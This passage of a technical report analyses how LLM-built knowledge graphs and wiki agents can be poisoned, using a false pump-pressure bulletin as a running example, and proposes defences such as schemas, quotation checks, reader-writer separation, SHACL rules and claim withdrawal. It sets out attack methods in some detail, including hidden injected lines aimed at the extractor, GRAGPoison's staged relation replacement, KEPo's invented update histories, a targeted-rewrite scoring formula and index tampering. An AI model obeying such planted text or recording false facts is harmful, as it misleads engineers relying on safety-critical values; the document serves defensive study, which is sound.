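A schema restricts the extractor's output to a fixed form. For pump claims, it could have fields for the equipment, property, number, unit, conditions and supporting quotation. Code rejects any output that has extra fields or uses a property that isn't on the approved list. It can also reject claims about equipment that the document's record doesn't name, which would stop a bulletin about P-101 from changing the graph's data on P-205.

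An evidence span handles the second part. The extractor must copy the words that support each claim, and code searches for those words in the converted text. The code should also check that the quotation contains the claimed number and unit. These two checks would treat the P-101 examples as follows.

| Extractor's output | Schema | Evidence span |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted relation, such as "can replace P-205" | Rejects it | Not needed |
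| 800 psi, quoting a sentence that says 80 | Accepts it | Rejects it, because the numbers differ |
| 800 psi, quoting the hidden line | Accepts it | Accepts it, unless the search covers only visible text |
| 120 psi, quoting the false bulletin | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| No claims at all | Accepts it | Has nothing to check |

In the third row, the hidden line contains the number 800, so the extractor can quote the attacker's instruction as its evidence. The code should therefore search a version of the document that contains only what a person can see.

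In the fourth row, the claim from the second bulletin passes the format and quotation checks even though its value is false, because an exact quotation proves only that the supplier wrote those words. Checking each property against a plausible range would reject 800 psi if no pump of this type exceeds 300 psi, but it would accept 120 psi. Only the rule that a supplier's claim can't replace a controlled value keeps the value at 80 psi.

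Neither check detects suppression, because an empty list is valid output. Code can find every number with a pressure unit in the chunk, and the pipeline can hold the chunk if the extractor neither used a value nor gave a reason for skipping it. This won't catch a suppressed warning that contains no numbers, but it protects claims about pressure values, which matter most here.

Exact matching also rejects some good claims. Qiao and Dick observed that models can unintentionally change text when they reproduce it, and changing a single hyphen is enough to break a match. It is safer to number the lines, have the extractor return line numbers, and use code to copy the text from those lines.

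A second model can judge whether a quotation supports its claim, such as whether "tested at 120 psi" supports a rated limit. But that model also reads the supplier's text, and Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool models used as judges, so the second model's approval should never override a failed check in code.

### Separating the reader from the writer

The strongest design keeps the model that reads untrusted text away from anything that can change the graph. Qiao and Dick did this for accuracy in the step that tidies their graph. The model receives a numbered batch of stored properties and returns instructions to merge, rename or keep them. A program checks that each instruction refers to an existing property before applying it to the stored data. Because the model never retypes a value, it can't change 80 to 800 by accident, and an attacker who hijacked it at this step couldn't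 make it type a new value. A bad merge could still do harm.

Wen and colleagues built a similar separation for agents. Their main agent never receives raw tool results. For each tool call, it starts a separate worker, which reads the result and returns only values that fit an agreed schema. With this isolation alone, 2.19% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Adding a component that checks the workers' tool calls and another that cleans suspicious text reduced the rate to 0.78%. On a second test, 4.25% of attacks on the full system succeeded. The full system completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% for an undefended agent.

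Wen and colleagues report that the system also resisted adaptive attackers, though their paper came out months before Kurakin and colleagues' much stronger attack. The more important limit for a knowledge graph is that isolation mainly stops text from determining the agent's next action. A worker is supposed to return values such as a pressure limit, so one that follows the hidden line can still return 800 in the correct field.

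For a wiki, the separation could work like this:

1. A reader model with no tools receives one chunk of the bulletin and returns claims in the schema.
2. Code checks the quotations and adds the source, revision and trust level from the manifest.
3. A writer model receives the accepted claims and the current P-101 page, but never the bulletin itself. It proposes changes to that page.
4. Code applies the changes and rejects any that touch another page or the conventions file.

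A false limit in the bulletin can still appear on the P-101 page as the supplier's claim. The bulletin can no longer directly affect the rest of the wiki, and neither model can send data out.

The trust level in step 2 doesn't depend on the bulletin's wording. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that the defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to rely on properties like this, which are hard for an attacker to manipulate.

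A list of fields has no place for explanation, such as a paragraph about why a seal tends to fail, whereas Karpathy's agent reads the whole source and can write a thoughtful summary. Adding a free-text field would solve this, but it would also let the hidden line pass from the reader to the writer. One compromise is for code to paste such passages onto the page as marked quotations and remove them before any model with editing rights reads the page.

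### Extraction errors without an attacker

An extractor also makes mistakes on documents that contain no attack, and some of these mistakes look just like the results of one. Omission is a serious example. In Qiao and Dick's comparison, the single prompt that asked for the whole graph at once fully captured only 10.5% of the properties in the staged pipeline's graph. It captured another 28.9% without at least one necessary detail, such as an operating condition, and missed the other 61% or so entirely, even though both methods used the same model and the same converted text.

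The staged pipeline fully captured 83.6% of the properties that the single prompt extracted and partly captured another 16.2%. After Qiao and Dick removed unsupported properties and split compound ones, the staged graph had about 17,200 properties and the single-prompt graph had about 2,100.

A language model judged this coverage, and the single prompt also had less detailed instructions, so chunking may not explain the whole difference. The comparison also can't detect properties that both methods missed. Still, the gap is far too large to be explained by judging errors, and extracting a whole data sheet in one call is a bad way to build an engineering graph.

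The staged method is slower. For a sensor with more than 800 properties, one round of tidying took about 17 minutes, and Qiao and Dick ran three rounds. But reading in small chunks should improve security, because a hidden instruction would reach only the facts in its own chunk instead of every fact in the document, as it would in a single prompt. Qiao and Dick didn't test attacks, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

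False claims can be much rarer than omissions. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, built a research agent that stores what it finds in a knowledge graph. They examined 6,014 triples, each made of two entities and the relation between them, from the first round of 100 research tasks. They classed 2.4% as anomalous:

- 1.48% were related to the evidence, but the evidence didn't state them directly.
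- 0.65% had no basis in the evidence.
- 0.27% distorted the relation, for example by reversing cause and effect.

At those rates, a graph of 10,000 claims would contain about 240 anomalies, of which 65 would have no basis and 27 would be distorted. Shi and colleagues don't say who judged the triples, and the figures leave out anything the extractor missed. They also found that the agent used only seven of the anomalous triples to guide its searches before correcting them, because it kept finding new evidence and revising the graph. An ingestion pipeline that reads each manual once can't correct its errors this way.

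Accidental errors are probably far more numerous than attacks in most companies, but they are scattered more or less at random, while an attacker picks the one value that matters. A pipeline could therefore keep its average error rate at 2.4% and still record 800 psi for P-101, so a low average error rate is weak evidence of safety against injection.

Small errors can also change the shape of a graph. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, tested every combination of four text-recognition tools and seven language models on 15 printed registers of wealthy families. They compared the resulting graphs with correct graphs of who belonged to which club.

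The extracted graphs usually had too many entities. In the Denver register, 67% of the sampled false links came from small misspellings of names, which created new people or clubs in the graph. In the worst case, the weakest model more than doubled the number of entities in one register. The extra entities broke the graph into disconnected pieces.

Cai and O'Connor found that most measures of a graph's structure were off by less than 8% when extraction reached an F1 score above 0.92. Two exceptions that matter for GraphRAG's community reports were the number of communities, which was off by 14% on average, and the number of disconnected pieces, which was off by 47%.

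The registers contain only one kind of relation, and the language models date from 2024, so 0.92 isn't a suitable target for engineering documents. The same mechanism does apply to them, though. If text recognition reads "P-101" as "P-1O1", with a letter O, the extractor creates a second pump and gives it the 80 psi limit. The quotation matches the converted text exactly, but the real P-101 gets no limit from that page. Checking every equipment number against the company's asset list would catch this error before the claim enters the graph.

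## How false statements spread through the graph

The supplier's second bulletin states a false limit of 120 psi for P-101 but contains no instruction. If the pipeline gives the bulletin the same weight as any other document, the false limit can change answers about equipment the bulletin never mentions.

### The bulletin's path

Suppose the graph already links P-101 to a relief valve called V-12, a pressure alarm and several possible replacement pumps.

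1. The extractor outputs the claim (P-101, has maximum pressure, 120 psi).
2. The pump's name matches an existing entity, so the pipeline attaches the claim to that entity, with all its links.
3. The model merges the descriptions of P-101. One gives 80 psi and the other says that the limit is now 120, so the merged text may well say that the limit has risen.
4. The model uses that description to write a community report on the cooling system. Reports on larger communities may repeat the number.
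5. An engineer asks whether V-12 could open at 110 psi instead of 80. The answering model sees a limit of 120 psi and approves the change.

The bulletin's number gets into step 5 through local search, the mode GraphRAG uses to look up particular items. As Liang and colleagues describe it, the software picks the entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question, which here would be the valve and probably the pump. It then gathers their relations, putting those that join two picked entities first and ranking better-connected entities ahead of others. Finally, it adds reports on the communities that contain the most picked entities.

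The false limit can therefore reach the answering model in the pump's description, in a relation and in a report. The three mentions look like sources that agree, although they all come from a single sentence by one supplier.

### Why older attacks do worse on graphs

PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack on ordinary RAG, uses separate false texts for each question. Each text states a wrong answer and repeats the question, which makes a search for that question likely to find it. Liang and colleagues planted five such texts per question and measured how often the system then gave any wrong answer.

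| Question set | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

They give several reasons for the drop. The extractor may leave the false statement out. When the model receives true and false statements together, it tends to write the accurate description. And if the false relation enters the graph, it often leads to an entity with few connections, so it ranks below the true relation.

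Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, found a steeper drop. They used different question sets and a stricter rule that counted only the attacker's chosen answer as a success. PoisonedRAG succeeded 79.8% of the time on ordinary RAG, 40.1% in GraphRAG's local search, and 10.7% in its global search, which answers broad questions from the community reports.

This doesn't make graphs safe. More than half of the answers in Liang and colleagues' test were still wrong, although that figure would include any questions the system gets wrong without an attack. The ranking advantage may also be weaker for a pump's pressure limit. In their malware example, the true answer ranks higher because it is linked to many other things in the graph, whereas 80 psi and 120 psi both attach directly to P-101. This point about pumps is an inference, since none of these question sets is about equipment ratings.

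Chen and colleagues also argue that prompt injection fails against GraphRAG, because a command to ignore earlier instructions contains no entities and so never enters the graph. Their argument is reasonable for generic commands aimed at the answering model. But the extractor reads every document before the graph exists, so an injected command can target the extractor instead. The hidden line in the supplier's first bulletin also mentions a pump and a pressure, which could be extracted into the graph.

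### Changing a relation that many questions share

Liang and colleagues designed an attack called GRAGPoison that exploits the graph. In their example, questions about how to detect the malware Stuxnet and how to mitigate it depend on which attack technique it uses, so one false technique in the graph can make both answers wrong.

The attacker knows which questions to target and can add text to the collection, but can't see the existing documents or the graph. The attack has three stages:

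- **Choosing relations.** A language model breaks each question into the facts needed to answer it. A program picks the fact that the most questions share, sets those questions aside, and repeats until it has covered them all.
- **Replacing them.** The model writes a false competitor for each chosen relation. It dates the change, says that the new fact replaces the old one, and gives a reason.
- **Adding support.** The model invents five more entities and links them to the false one, so that it has enough connections to rank highly.

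When GPT-4o wrote the false text, GRAGPoison caused wrong answers to between 75.8% and 96.4% of the questions in each set, and used less text than PoisonedRAG. Each false relation affected two or three questions on average. Going from no supporting relations to three raised the success rate by 40 to 60%. Leaving out the date lowered the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. Liang and colleagues used dates later than the model's training data, which makes the model less likely to answer from that data.

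A genuine revision notice also includes a date, a reason and a statement of what it replaces. A supplier who writes the false bulletin in the same style would therefore use much of this technique without having heard of it.

Adding more genuine documents barely weakened the attack. Its success rate was 92.5% when the graph contained a quarter of MuSiQue's text and 89.2% when it contained all the text. Rephrasing the questions helped by at most 2.9 percentage points. A filter meant to spot machine-written text did little better than chance on text from GPT-4o.

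Trust labels worked much better. Liang and colleagues added a line to every passage rating its trustworthiness, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. This cut the attack's success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, they already knew which passages were questionable, and nearly half of the answers were still wrong. A label in the text only influences the model, so it is safer to use the same information in code that stops a supplier's claim from replacing a controlled value.

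### Presenting a falsehood as an update

KEPo relies even more on the idea that facts change over time. The attacker asks the system a question to learn its current answer, then has a language model write a short history that starts with an invented earlier state, then gives the true current fact, and ends with the false one as the latest development. The true fact links the text to well-connected parts of the graph, and the order of events makes the false one look current.

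Against P-101, a supplier with a copy of the manual could skip the question, because the manual already gives the current limit.

KEPo produced the attacker's answer 72.2% of the time in GraphRAG's local search and 31.7% in global search. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the small amount of planted text, which can't easily dominate a whole community's report. The false bulletin is therefore probably more dangerous for a question about P-101's limit than for one about which cooling systems need investment.

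Removing the invented history cut the attack's success rate on questions about stories from 63.3% to 36.6% in LightRAG's local search. Changing the model that writes the answers made little difference. With Gemini, Claude 4, Qwen3 or Llama 3.1, the attack succeeded in 57% to 76% of local searches, depending on the question set.

Chen and colleagues tried three defences: rephrasing the question, telling the model to ignore planted instructions, and filtering out suspicious commands. None lowered the attack's success rate by even one percentage point. The last two could not help because they target commands, and the planted text contains none.

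### Changing a few words in a trusted document

An attacker may also be able to edit one of the pipeline's trusted documents. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks that edit existing documents without adding new ones.

The targeted attack rewrites facts to produce a chosen false answer. It looks for a community where a small edit should have a large effect, using the score

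(1 + *D*)(1 + *C*) / log(1 + *L*).

Here *D* is the target entity's number of connections, *C* measures how often that entity lies on the shortest path between other entities, and *L* is the length of the community's summary. The score is highest when the entity is central and the summary is short. The attacker then picks the most influential passages about the entity and has a language model rewrite them in the same style.

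This produced the false answer for 89.5% to 93.1% of the targeted questions, depending on the document. Rewriting only the best passage succeeded about 56% of the time, and rewriting three succeeded about 91%. The smallest successful change reported was 48 words, but the average was between 155 and 334. The attacker supposedly can't see the victim's graph, but calculating the score requires a graph, so the attacker would have to build a copy from the same text.

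A graph builder relies on names, pronouns and phrases such as "the company" to recognise that two passages are about the same thing. The universal attack, which doesn't target any particular question, makes these references vaguer, so that the builder splits one entity into several. Changing 60 words in a long Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War lowered GraphRAG's accuracy from 95% to 50% and LightRAG's from 90% to 45%. Swapping words for synonyms lowered both only to 85%.

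In GraphRAG, the number of relations rose from 379 to 390, but only 28% of the original relations remained. Counting entities and relations after each run would therefore miss this kind of damage.

The tests used 20 to 30 questions per document, so each question changes the accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Wen, Chen and colleagues give no figures for rebuilding the graph from unchanged text. Extraction can vary between runs, so the attack may not have caused some of the missing relations. The fall in accuracy is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

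A careless editor who changes "P-101" to "the unit" to avoid repetition could do similar harm, because the extractor may attach the 80 psi limit to an entity called "the unit".

Hashes protect an approved manual from later edits. They are less help with tickets and shared notes, which people are supposed to edit.

### Tampering with the finished index

In *Hop-Decayed Influence*, Park, Le and Cooper (2026) attacked the structures that graph software builds to speed up and guide retrieval, including summaries, links between levels of the graph, and stored ranking scores.

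Their attacker needs a set of typical questions and write access to the finished index. An outside supplier wouldn't normally have that access, but an insider or someone who had broken into the database might. An agent that maintains an LLM wiki has write access by design, so a hijacked agent could probably make similar changes.

The attacker first works out which entities affect the most questions. An entity scores 1 for a question that names it, 0.5 if it is one link away from a named entity, 0.25 if it is two links away, and so on up to four links. The total for an entity *v* is

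influence(*v*) = Σ 0.5<sup>*d*</sup>,

where *d* is the number of links and the sum runs over the entities named in all the questions. A shared cooling-water tank might score higher than any single pump, because questions about every pump lead to it. The attacker then adds misleading links to the top-scoring entities, corrupts their summaries or changes their ranking scores.

After the changes, the system gave wrong answers to 88.2% to 94.4% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, depending on the software and question set. Each change affected 3.4 to 6 questions on average. In HippoRAG 2, another graph-based system, 49 changes among 311,419 stored items were enough to reach the highest rate.

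In the same tests, GRAGPoison, an attack that only adds text, succeeded 85.6% to 88.7% of the time. Write access to the index therefore raised the attacker's success rate by at most about seven percentage points, and on one combination of software and question set there was no gain. Restricting write access is easy and worth doing, but controlling which documents enter matters at least as much.

Text filters detected fewer than 0.1% of the changes. Park, Le and Cooper acknowledge that such filters are poorly suited to detecting altered links and scores, which aren't text. A simple precaution is to let only the ingestion software write to the index, and to hash the index files after each build so that later changes show up.

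### Comparing the attacks

The studies assume different attacker capabilities and measure success differently, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous attack. These are the main results for GraphRAG.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Amount of change | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAGPoison | Can add text | 105–133 tokens per question | Any wrong answer | 76–96% |
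| KEPo | Can add text and query the system | One text per question, with little gain beyond 120 words | The attacker's answer | 72% local, 32% global |
| Targeted rewrite | Can edit existing text | 155–334 words on average | The attacker's answer | 90–93% |
| Universal wording attack | Can edit existing text | 60 words in one long article | Lower accuracy overall | 95% falls to 50% |
| Index tampering | Can change the finished index | 300–450 changes | A correct answer becomes wrong | 88–92% |

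Chen and colleagues' version of GRAGPoison averaged 53.8% in local search and 10.7% in global search. On MuSiQue, it reached 80.2% in local search, closer to the 89.2% that Liang and colleagues measured. Much of the difference between the two teams' results therefore seems to come from the choice of questions and search mode.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) also criticizes testing attacks under separate conditions, and compares text and graph attacks on the same UK building regulations.

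The studies in the table used questions about general knowledge, geography, medicine, malware and stories, and none used engineering manuals. Most of the graph systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A newer model may extract facts more accurately, but it would probably still record the bulletin's false limit.

### False facts that look like policy

An agent with long-term memory decides what to keep from the documents it reads, much like an agent that maintains a wiki. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort attacks on such memory into six classes:

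- a direct command to remember something
- a command that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes"
- a false statement repeated until the agent includes it in a summary
- a false fact phrased as ordinary policy or knowledge
- an invented record of how an earlier task succeeded
- a task that leads the agent to save a harmful step as part of a reusable procedure

In one example of false policy, a network guide says that re-entering a password at a certain web address is standard procedure. An engineering equivalent might say that operators routinely run P-101 at 110 psi while flushing the pipes. Neither sentence tells the agent to do or remember anything, but both look worth keeping.

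The repetition attack exploits how agents shorten a long history. The model treats a statement that appears several times as important, even when the wording varies, so it keeps that statement and drops other details.

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how often each agent stored the false statement, then how often a stored statement affected a later session. The last column is the product of the two rates.

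| Attack | Agent | Stored | Affected a later session, if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False policy | OpenClaw | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| False policy | Hermes | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Repetition | OpenClaw | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Repetition | Hermes | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |

Both agents used the same model, so the large difference comes from their design. Hermes stores information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model triggers a lookup. An ingestion pipeline seems closer to Hermes, because its purpose is to store facts from the documents it receives.

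Repetition may matter less for retrieval from a graph. Liang and colleagues found that extra copies of the same planted text barely improved the GRAGPoison attack once the false relation was in the graph. Repetition is probably a greater risk when a model summarises, such as when it merges descriptions or revises wiki pages. If the supplier repeats 120 psi in a bulletin, a cover email and a list of common questions, the model could mistake one company's statement for agreement among three sources. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't prevent this, because the wording differs.

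Injection detectors do little to catch false policy statements. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tested without retraining caught 84% of the attacks that contained commands or other obvious signs, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content.

### Claims the model cannot check

A model can sometimes reject a false statement because it already has the correct information. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied when this happens, using AI agents that look for ways to exploit software vulnerabilities. They gave the agents realistic technical articles, each containing a false claim, such as that a built-in protection blocks the attack. Each article took only 30 to 60 minutes to write.

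On real vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three famous, thoroughly documented cases. It accepted all seven claims about newer vulnerabilities that concerned how the software behaves while running, which the agent couldn't see. It rejected an eighth claim about a newer vulnerability because it knew enough about the software, though an earlier model had accepted that claim.

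Park, Choi and Nam call the dividing line the Verification Boundary, and place each claim at one of three levels:

- **Code-verifiable.** The material in front of the agent settles the question, so the agent rejects the false claim.
- **Knowledge-verifiable.** The material doesn't settle it, but a model that knows the subject may reject the claim.
- **Runtime-dependent.** Neither the material nor the model's knowledge is enough, and the agent accepts the claim.

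The idea is convincing, but the evidence for it is weak. Each vulnerability had only one false claim, and Park, Choi and Nam assigned the levels partly by looking at which claims the agent had accepted. The levels therefore describe these results but can't yet be used to predict new ones.

Two defences helped. Telling the agent to separate checked claims from unchecked ones cut its acceptance of false claims from 100% to almost zero on five challenges involving behaviour it couldn't observe, though it could fall back on the program's source code. Retrieving several documents also helped when at least one was correct. Neither defence can supply the right answer when the false document is the only source.

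### What this suggests for private engineering data

None of these studies tested a company's private engineering records, so what follows is inference.

A model has probably never seen the pressure limit for one company's P-101. It may know that 5,000 psi is absurd for this type of pump, but 80 and 120 psi are both plausible. A newer model with more general knowledge is unlikely to do much better, because the limit isn't general knowledge. The Verification Boundary would normally place the false limit among the claims that a model can't check.

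Private data also has an advantage because the company often holds the correct answer in a controlled document, whereas there may be no reliable source yet for a new software vulnerability.

That advantage depends on the pipeline putting the right document in the prompt. If revision C is there with its 80 psi footer, the model can detect that the bulletin conflicts with it and may report the conflict. But the extractor usually processes one chunk at a time, so it gets the bulletin alone. If the converter has also dropped revision C's footer, even a model that later compares all the retrieved text will find no mention of 80 psi. It will find revision B's 100 psi and a newer notice giving 120 psi, which is good reason to favor the notice.

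## Merging, tracing and withdrawing claims

A false claim is much harder to remove once the pipeline has merged it with what the graph already holds. Before merging, "P-101 has maximum pressure 120 psi" is one supplier's statement in a list of new claims. Afterwards, it may be half a sentence in the pump's description, with nothing to show which document it came from. It is therefore worth dividing the write to the graph into steps that a team can inspect and undo:

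1. **Stage.** Code puts the new claims in a separate store that no query reads.
2. **Match.** Code works out which existing entity each claim is about.
3. **Check.** Code converts units and rejects relations and values that the rules don't permit.
4. **Compare.** Code looks up what the graph already holds about the same property of the same equipment.
5. **Decide.** Code accepts the claim, keeps both claims with their sources, or holds the new one for review.

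Some graph software already stages document updates to protect against half-finished changes, but this doesn't keep false claims out of the graph. According to FalkorDB's *Incremental Updates*, the documentation for a graph-building toolkit, the software replaces a document by writing the new version under a temporary name beside the old one, then switching over at a single commit point. If the program crashes before that point, the old version stays in place. However, the new version's entities and relations go straight into the live graph, and the rollback leaves them there. A team that wants to inspect claims first therefore needs its own staging store.

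### Matching entities

The pipeline can split one pump into two, and it can also merge two pumps into one, giving each the other's limits. Suppose P-101A is a standby pump with a stronger casing and a limit of 150 psi. Its name differs from "P-101" by one character, as does "P101", a harmless variant of "P-101".

FalkorDB first merges entities that have the same normalised name and type. A language model then compares each new entity with the existing ones whose names are most similar. An older version of FalkorDB's documentation describes matching by exact name only, so an upgrade can change which pumps FalkorDB merges. The team also has to run the merging command after loading a batch, or duplicates from different documents stay in the graph.

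A model is useful for recognising that "cooling-water pump" and "CW pump" mean the same thing. It's unreliable at matching equipment numbers, where a single letter can distinguish two machines, so code should match those against the company's asset list. The list can also hold accepted spellings. The model can suggest a match for anything that isn't on the list, for an engineer to confirm. Each claim should also keep the name exactly as it appears in the source, so that someone can reverse a bad merge.

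### Units and permitted relations

A limit of 80 psi is about 5.5 bar or 552 kPa. Without converting units, the pipeline would report a conflict between documents that agree. It also has to distinguish gauge pressure from absolute pressure, because 80 psi above atmospheric pressure is about 95 psi absolute. The pipeline should store the converted number with the original number and unit, in case the conversion was wrong.

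Relations need the same treatment. Zeng, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *LEC-KG*, built a graph from Chinese reports on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. When they let the model name relations freely, it produced more than 200 expressions, including "locatedIn", "situatedAt" and "withinRegionOf" for the same relation. They reduced these to 89 permitted relations and specified which types of entity each one may join. In a pump graph, free naming could hide a conflict. Code that compares only claims with the same relation name would not compare a claim that P-101 "has maximum pressure" 80 psi with a claim that it "is rated to" 120 psi.

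Zeng and colleagues also trained a second model to score how well each claim fits the patterns in the graph. Claims with low scores go back to the extractor with some alternative relations to consider. The full system raised F1 from 25.6% to 36.8%, and from 6.7% to 13.3% on rare relations, but it is still far too inaccurate for design values. The scoring model learns from claims that the extractor produced, so a high score means only that a claim looks normal, as a pump limit of 120 psi would even if it were wrong.

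### What a constraint language can check

A constraint language lets engineers write rules about the graph separately from the pipeline's code. The best known is SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a World Wide Web Consortium standard for graphs stored in RDF, a common format for linked data. Suppose engineers know that no pump of P-101's type can take more than 200 psi. This rule requires P-101 to have exactly one current maximum pressure, no higher than 200:

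```
ex:P101PressureRule a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetNode ex:P-101 ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:maxPressurePsi ;
        sh:minCount 1 ;
        sh:maxCount 1 ;
        sh:maxInclusive 200
    ] .
```

| Current value in the graph | Result |
|---|---|
| 800 | Violation, because it is above 200 |
| 80 and 120 | Violation, because there are two values |
| None | Violation, because a value is missing |
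| 120 | Passes |
| 100, from superseded revision B | Passes |
| 5.5, from a document in bar whose unit was lost | Passes |

A lower bound of 20 psi would catch the last error, but not the false 120. The pipeline should also run the rule on the staged and existing claims together, before it replaces anything. If it replaces 80 with 120 first, the graph again has just one value and passes.

A SHACL validator only reports violations, so the pipeline has to block any write that fails validation. The rule also works only if the value is in a defined field. GraphRAG and LightRAG put much of their information in text descriptions, and SHACL can't extract the pump's 120 psi limit from a sentence.

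### When claims conflict

Code can resolve some apparent conflicts by comparing the conditions under which each claim applies. P-101 might have a limit of 80 psi at 20 °C and 60 psi at 90 °C, and both claims would be true.

As an example of a real conflict, suppose the pipeline has received revision C (80 psi), three stray copies of revision B (100 psi) and the false bulletin (120 psi), which is the newest of these documents.

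| Rule | Result for P-101 |
|---|---|
| Newest wins | 120 psi |
| Majority wins | 100 psi |
| Most trusted source wins | 80 psi, if the pipeline knows that revision B is superseded |
| A person decides | 80 psi, if the reviewer checks the document-control register |

A **newest wins** rule depends on which date the software uses. AWS Labs' *Versioned Updates* describes a toolkit that orders versions of a document by when they were extracted. When someone loads a changed document, the toolkit archives the previous version and treats the one just loaded as current. If it treats revisions B and C as versions of the same document, reloading revision B from a restored folder could make it current again.

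Using the date printed in the document prevents that accident but helps an attacker, who can type any date. The supplier could call the false bulletin "Amendment 1 to the P-101 manual, revision C" and date it next month. Liang and colleagues' attack used this kind of dated notice, so the pipeline should act on an amendment only if it appears in document control's register.

The **most trusted source wins** rule stops the false bulletin, but it can also suppress a true one. If the supplier discovers a faulty batch of seals and correctly lowers the limit to 60 psi, engineers still see the controlled manual's value of 80. A reasonable exception is to show a warning when a known supplier reports a more cautious value, such as a lower maximum pressure or a higher minimum flow. An attacker could use this exception to make a plant run below capacity, so the stored value shouldn't change until an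 engineer has checked the warning.

A **majority-wins** rule counts copies as independent support. If three independent sources each have a 10% chance of giving a wrong limit, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, but it is 10% if two of them copied the third. Hashes identify exact copies, and grouping documents by issuer prevents a supplier's repeated claim from being counted more than once. Neither method detects when five distributors have copied the same old catalogue in different words. The number of sources can help decide which conflicts a reviewer sees first, but it shouldn't be used to set a pressure limit.

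**Having a person decide** is the safest rule for a small number of important conflicts. Guo and colleagues' LightRAG now has a tool for doing this when documents have the same claimed source identity. The tool lists the documents, the operator chooses one, and the tool marks the others as duplicates without deleting their content. The rule works poorly when reviewers have hundreds of cases, or when the screen shows only "80 → 120, newer document". Reviewers need to see both passages, where each document came from, and what is recorded about it in the register.

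A workable policy combines the rules. If the register shows that one revision replaces another, code makes the change. If a less trusted source disagrees with a controlled value, the graph keeps both, and answers give the controlled value with a note about the other. If two controlled documents disagree and the register doesn't resolve the conflict, a person decides.

### Revisions and dates as data

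The revision and its dates belong in separate fields that code can compare. A model that infers the order of revisions from phrases such as "supersedes the March issue" will sometimes get it wrong.

Suppose the company plans to fit P-101 with a stronger casing on 1 April. On 2 March, document control issues revision D, which raises the limit from 80 psi to 110 psi from 1 April. The pipeline ingests it on 5 March. If the graph treats the most recently ingested limit as current, engineers will see 110 psi for nearly four weeks while the pump still has its old casing. If the graph uses the effective date instead, it will show 80 psi until 1 April. If the work could be late, it is safer to keep the limit at 80 psi until someone records that the new casing is in place.

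The old claim should stay in the graph with an end date. Each claim also needs the date the pipeline stored it. An investigator can then find both the limit that applied on a given day and the limit the graph showed engineers that day, which may have been different.

### Provenance for every claim and description

For the 80 psi claim, the provenance record would list revision C, its hash and the footer passage. It should also include the versions of the converter, the extractor and its prompt. If the team later discovers that one version of the converter dropped footers, it can find every document that version processed.

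Descriptions and summaries need provenance too. In a trial on UK building regulations, poisoned text got past filters in descriptions that had no provenance. A list of sources for the whole description doesn't show which document supplied the sentence about 120 psi, so the model should give the identifiers of the supporting claims after each sentence. Code can then check that those claims exist and contain the same numbers as the sentence.

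It's simpler to have code, rather than the model, write design values. The code can fill in a line such as "Maximum pressure: 80 psi (revision C)" from the current claim and update the line whenever the claim changes.

Software may limit how much provenance it stores. According to Guo and colleagues' documentation, LightRAG limits the number of source files listed for each entity or relation. Past that limit, it stops adding new file names to the store it uses for similarity searches. The entry there for a pump that appears in hundreds of work orders could therefore omit the latest bulletin. LightRAG also keeps separate records to find a document's contributions when deleting it. It's worth running the repair tool that checks for missing records before a withdrawal.

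### Withdrawing a bad document

Once the company learns that the supplier's bulletin is false, it has to do more than delete the file:

1. **Stop using its claims.** Code marks every claim from the bulletin as withdrawn, so queries ignore them immediately. It also blocks the bulletin's hash, or an overnight job may load the file again.
2. **Trace what came from them.** This includes merged descriptions, community reports, wiki pages and saved answers. The team should also check other files from the same supplier.
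3. **Restore what they replaced.** If 120 psi had displaced 80, removing it could leave the pump without a limit.
4. **Regenerate the text.** The model rewrites the affected descriptions from the remaining claims, then the reports based on those descriptions. Deleting "120 psi" from the old text isn't enough, because the model may have drawn a conclusion from it, such as that P-101 can replace another pump.
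5. **Notify users.** A log of each answer, with the user and the claims in the prompt, shows who received the false limit.

The bulletin's claim might have been in the prompt for 40 answers but affected only three. The engineer who asked whether relief valve V-12 could open at 110 psi should get a phone call the same day, because someone may already have adjusted the valve.

LightRAG gained its deletion feature in August 2025. Guo and colleagues explain that the software speeds up rebuilding by reusing model responses saved during ingestion. This works well when the deleted document was the problem. If the extractor caused the errors, the saved responses contain them too, so the team maintaining the graph has to extract the facts again.

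LightRAG also saves answers by default and returns the saved answer when someone repeats a question with the same settings. After withdrawing a claim, a team should clear the saved answers with LightRAG's separate tool for this, or an engineer who repeats an earlier question may still be told 120 psi.

FalkorDB records which chunks support each relation. When someone deletes a document, FalkorDB removes the relations that came only from that document and removes the document's text from entity descriptions. But once an entity has more than five descriptions, a model condenses them into a summary, and FalkorDB can't remove one document's contribution from it. FalkorDB rebuilds the summary if a recent version of the software wrote all the remaining records. Otherwise, it keeps the old summary. A false limit could therefore survive the deletion of its only source and remain in text that an answering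 model is likely to read.

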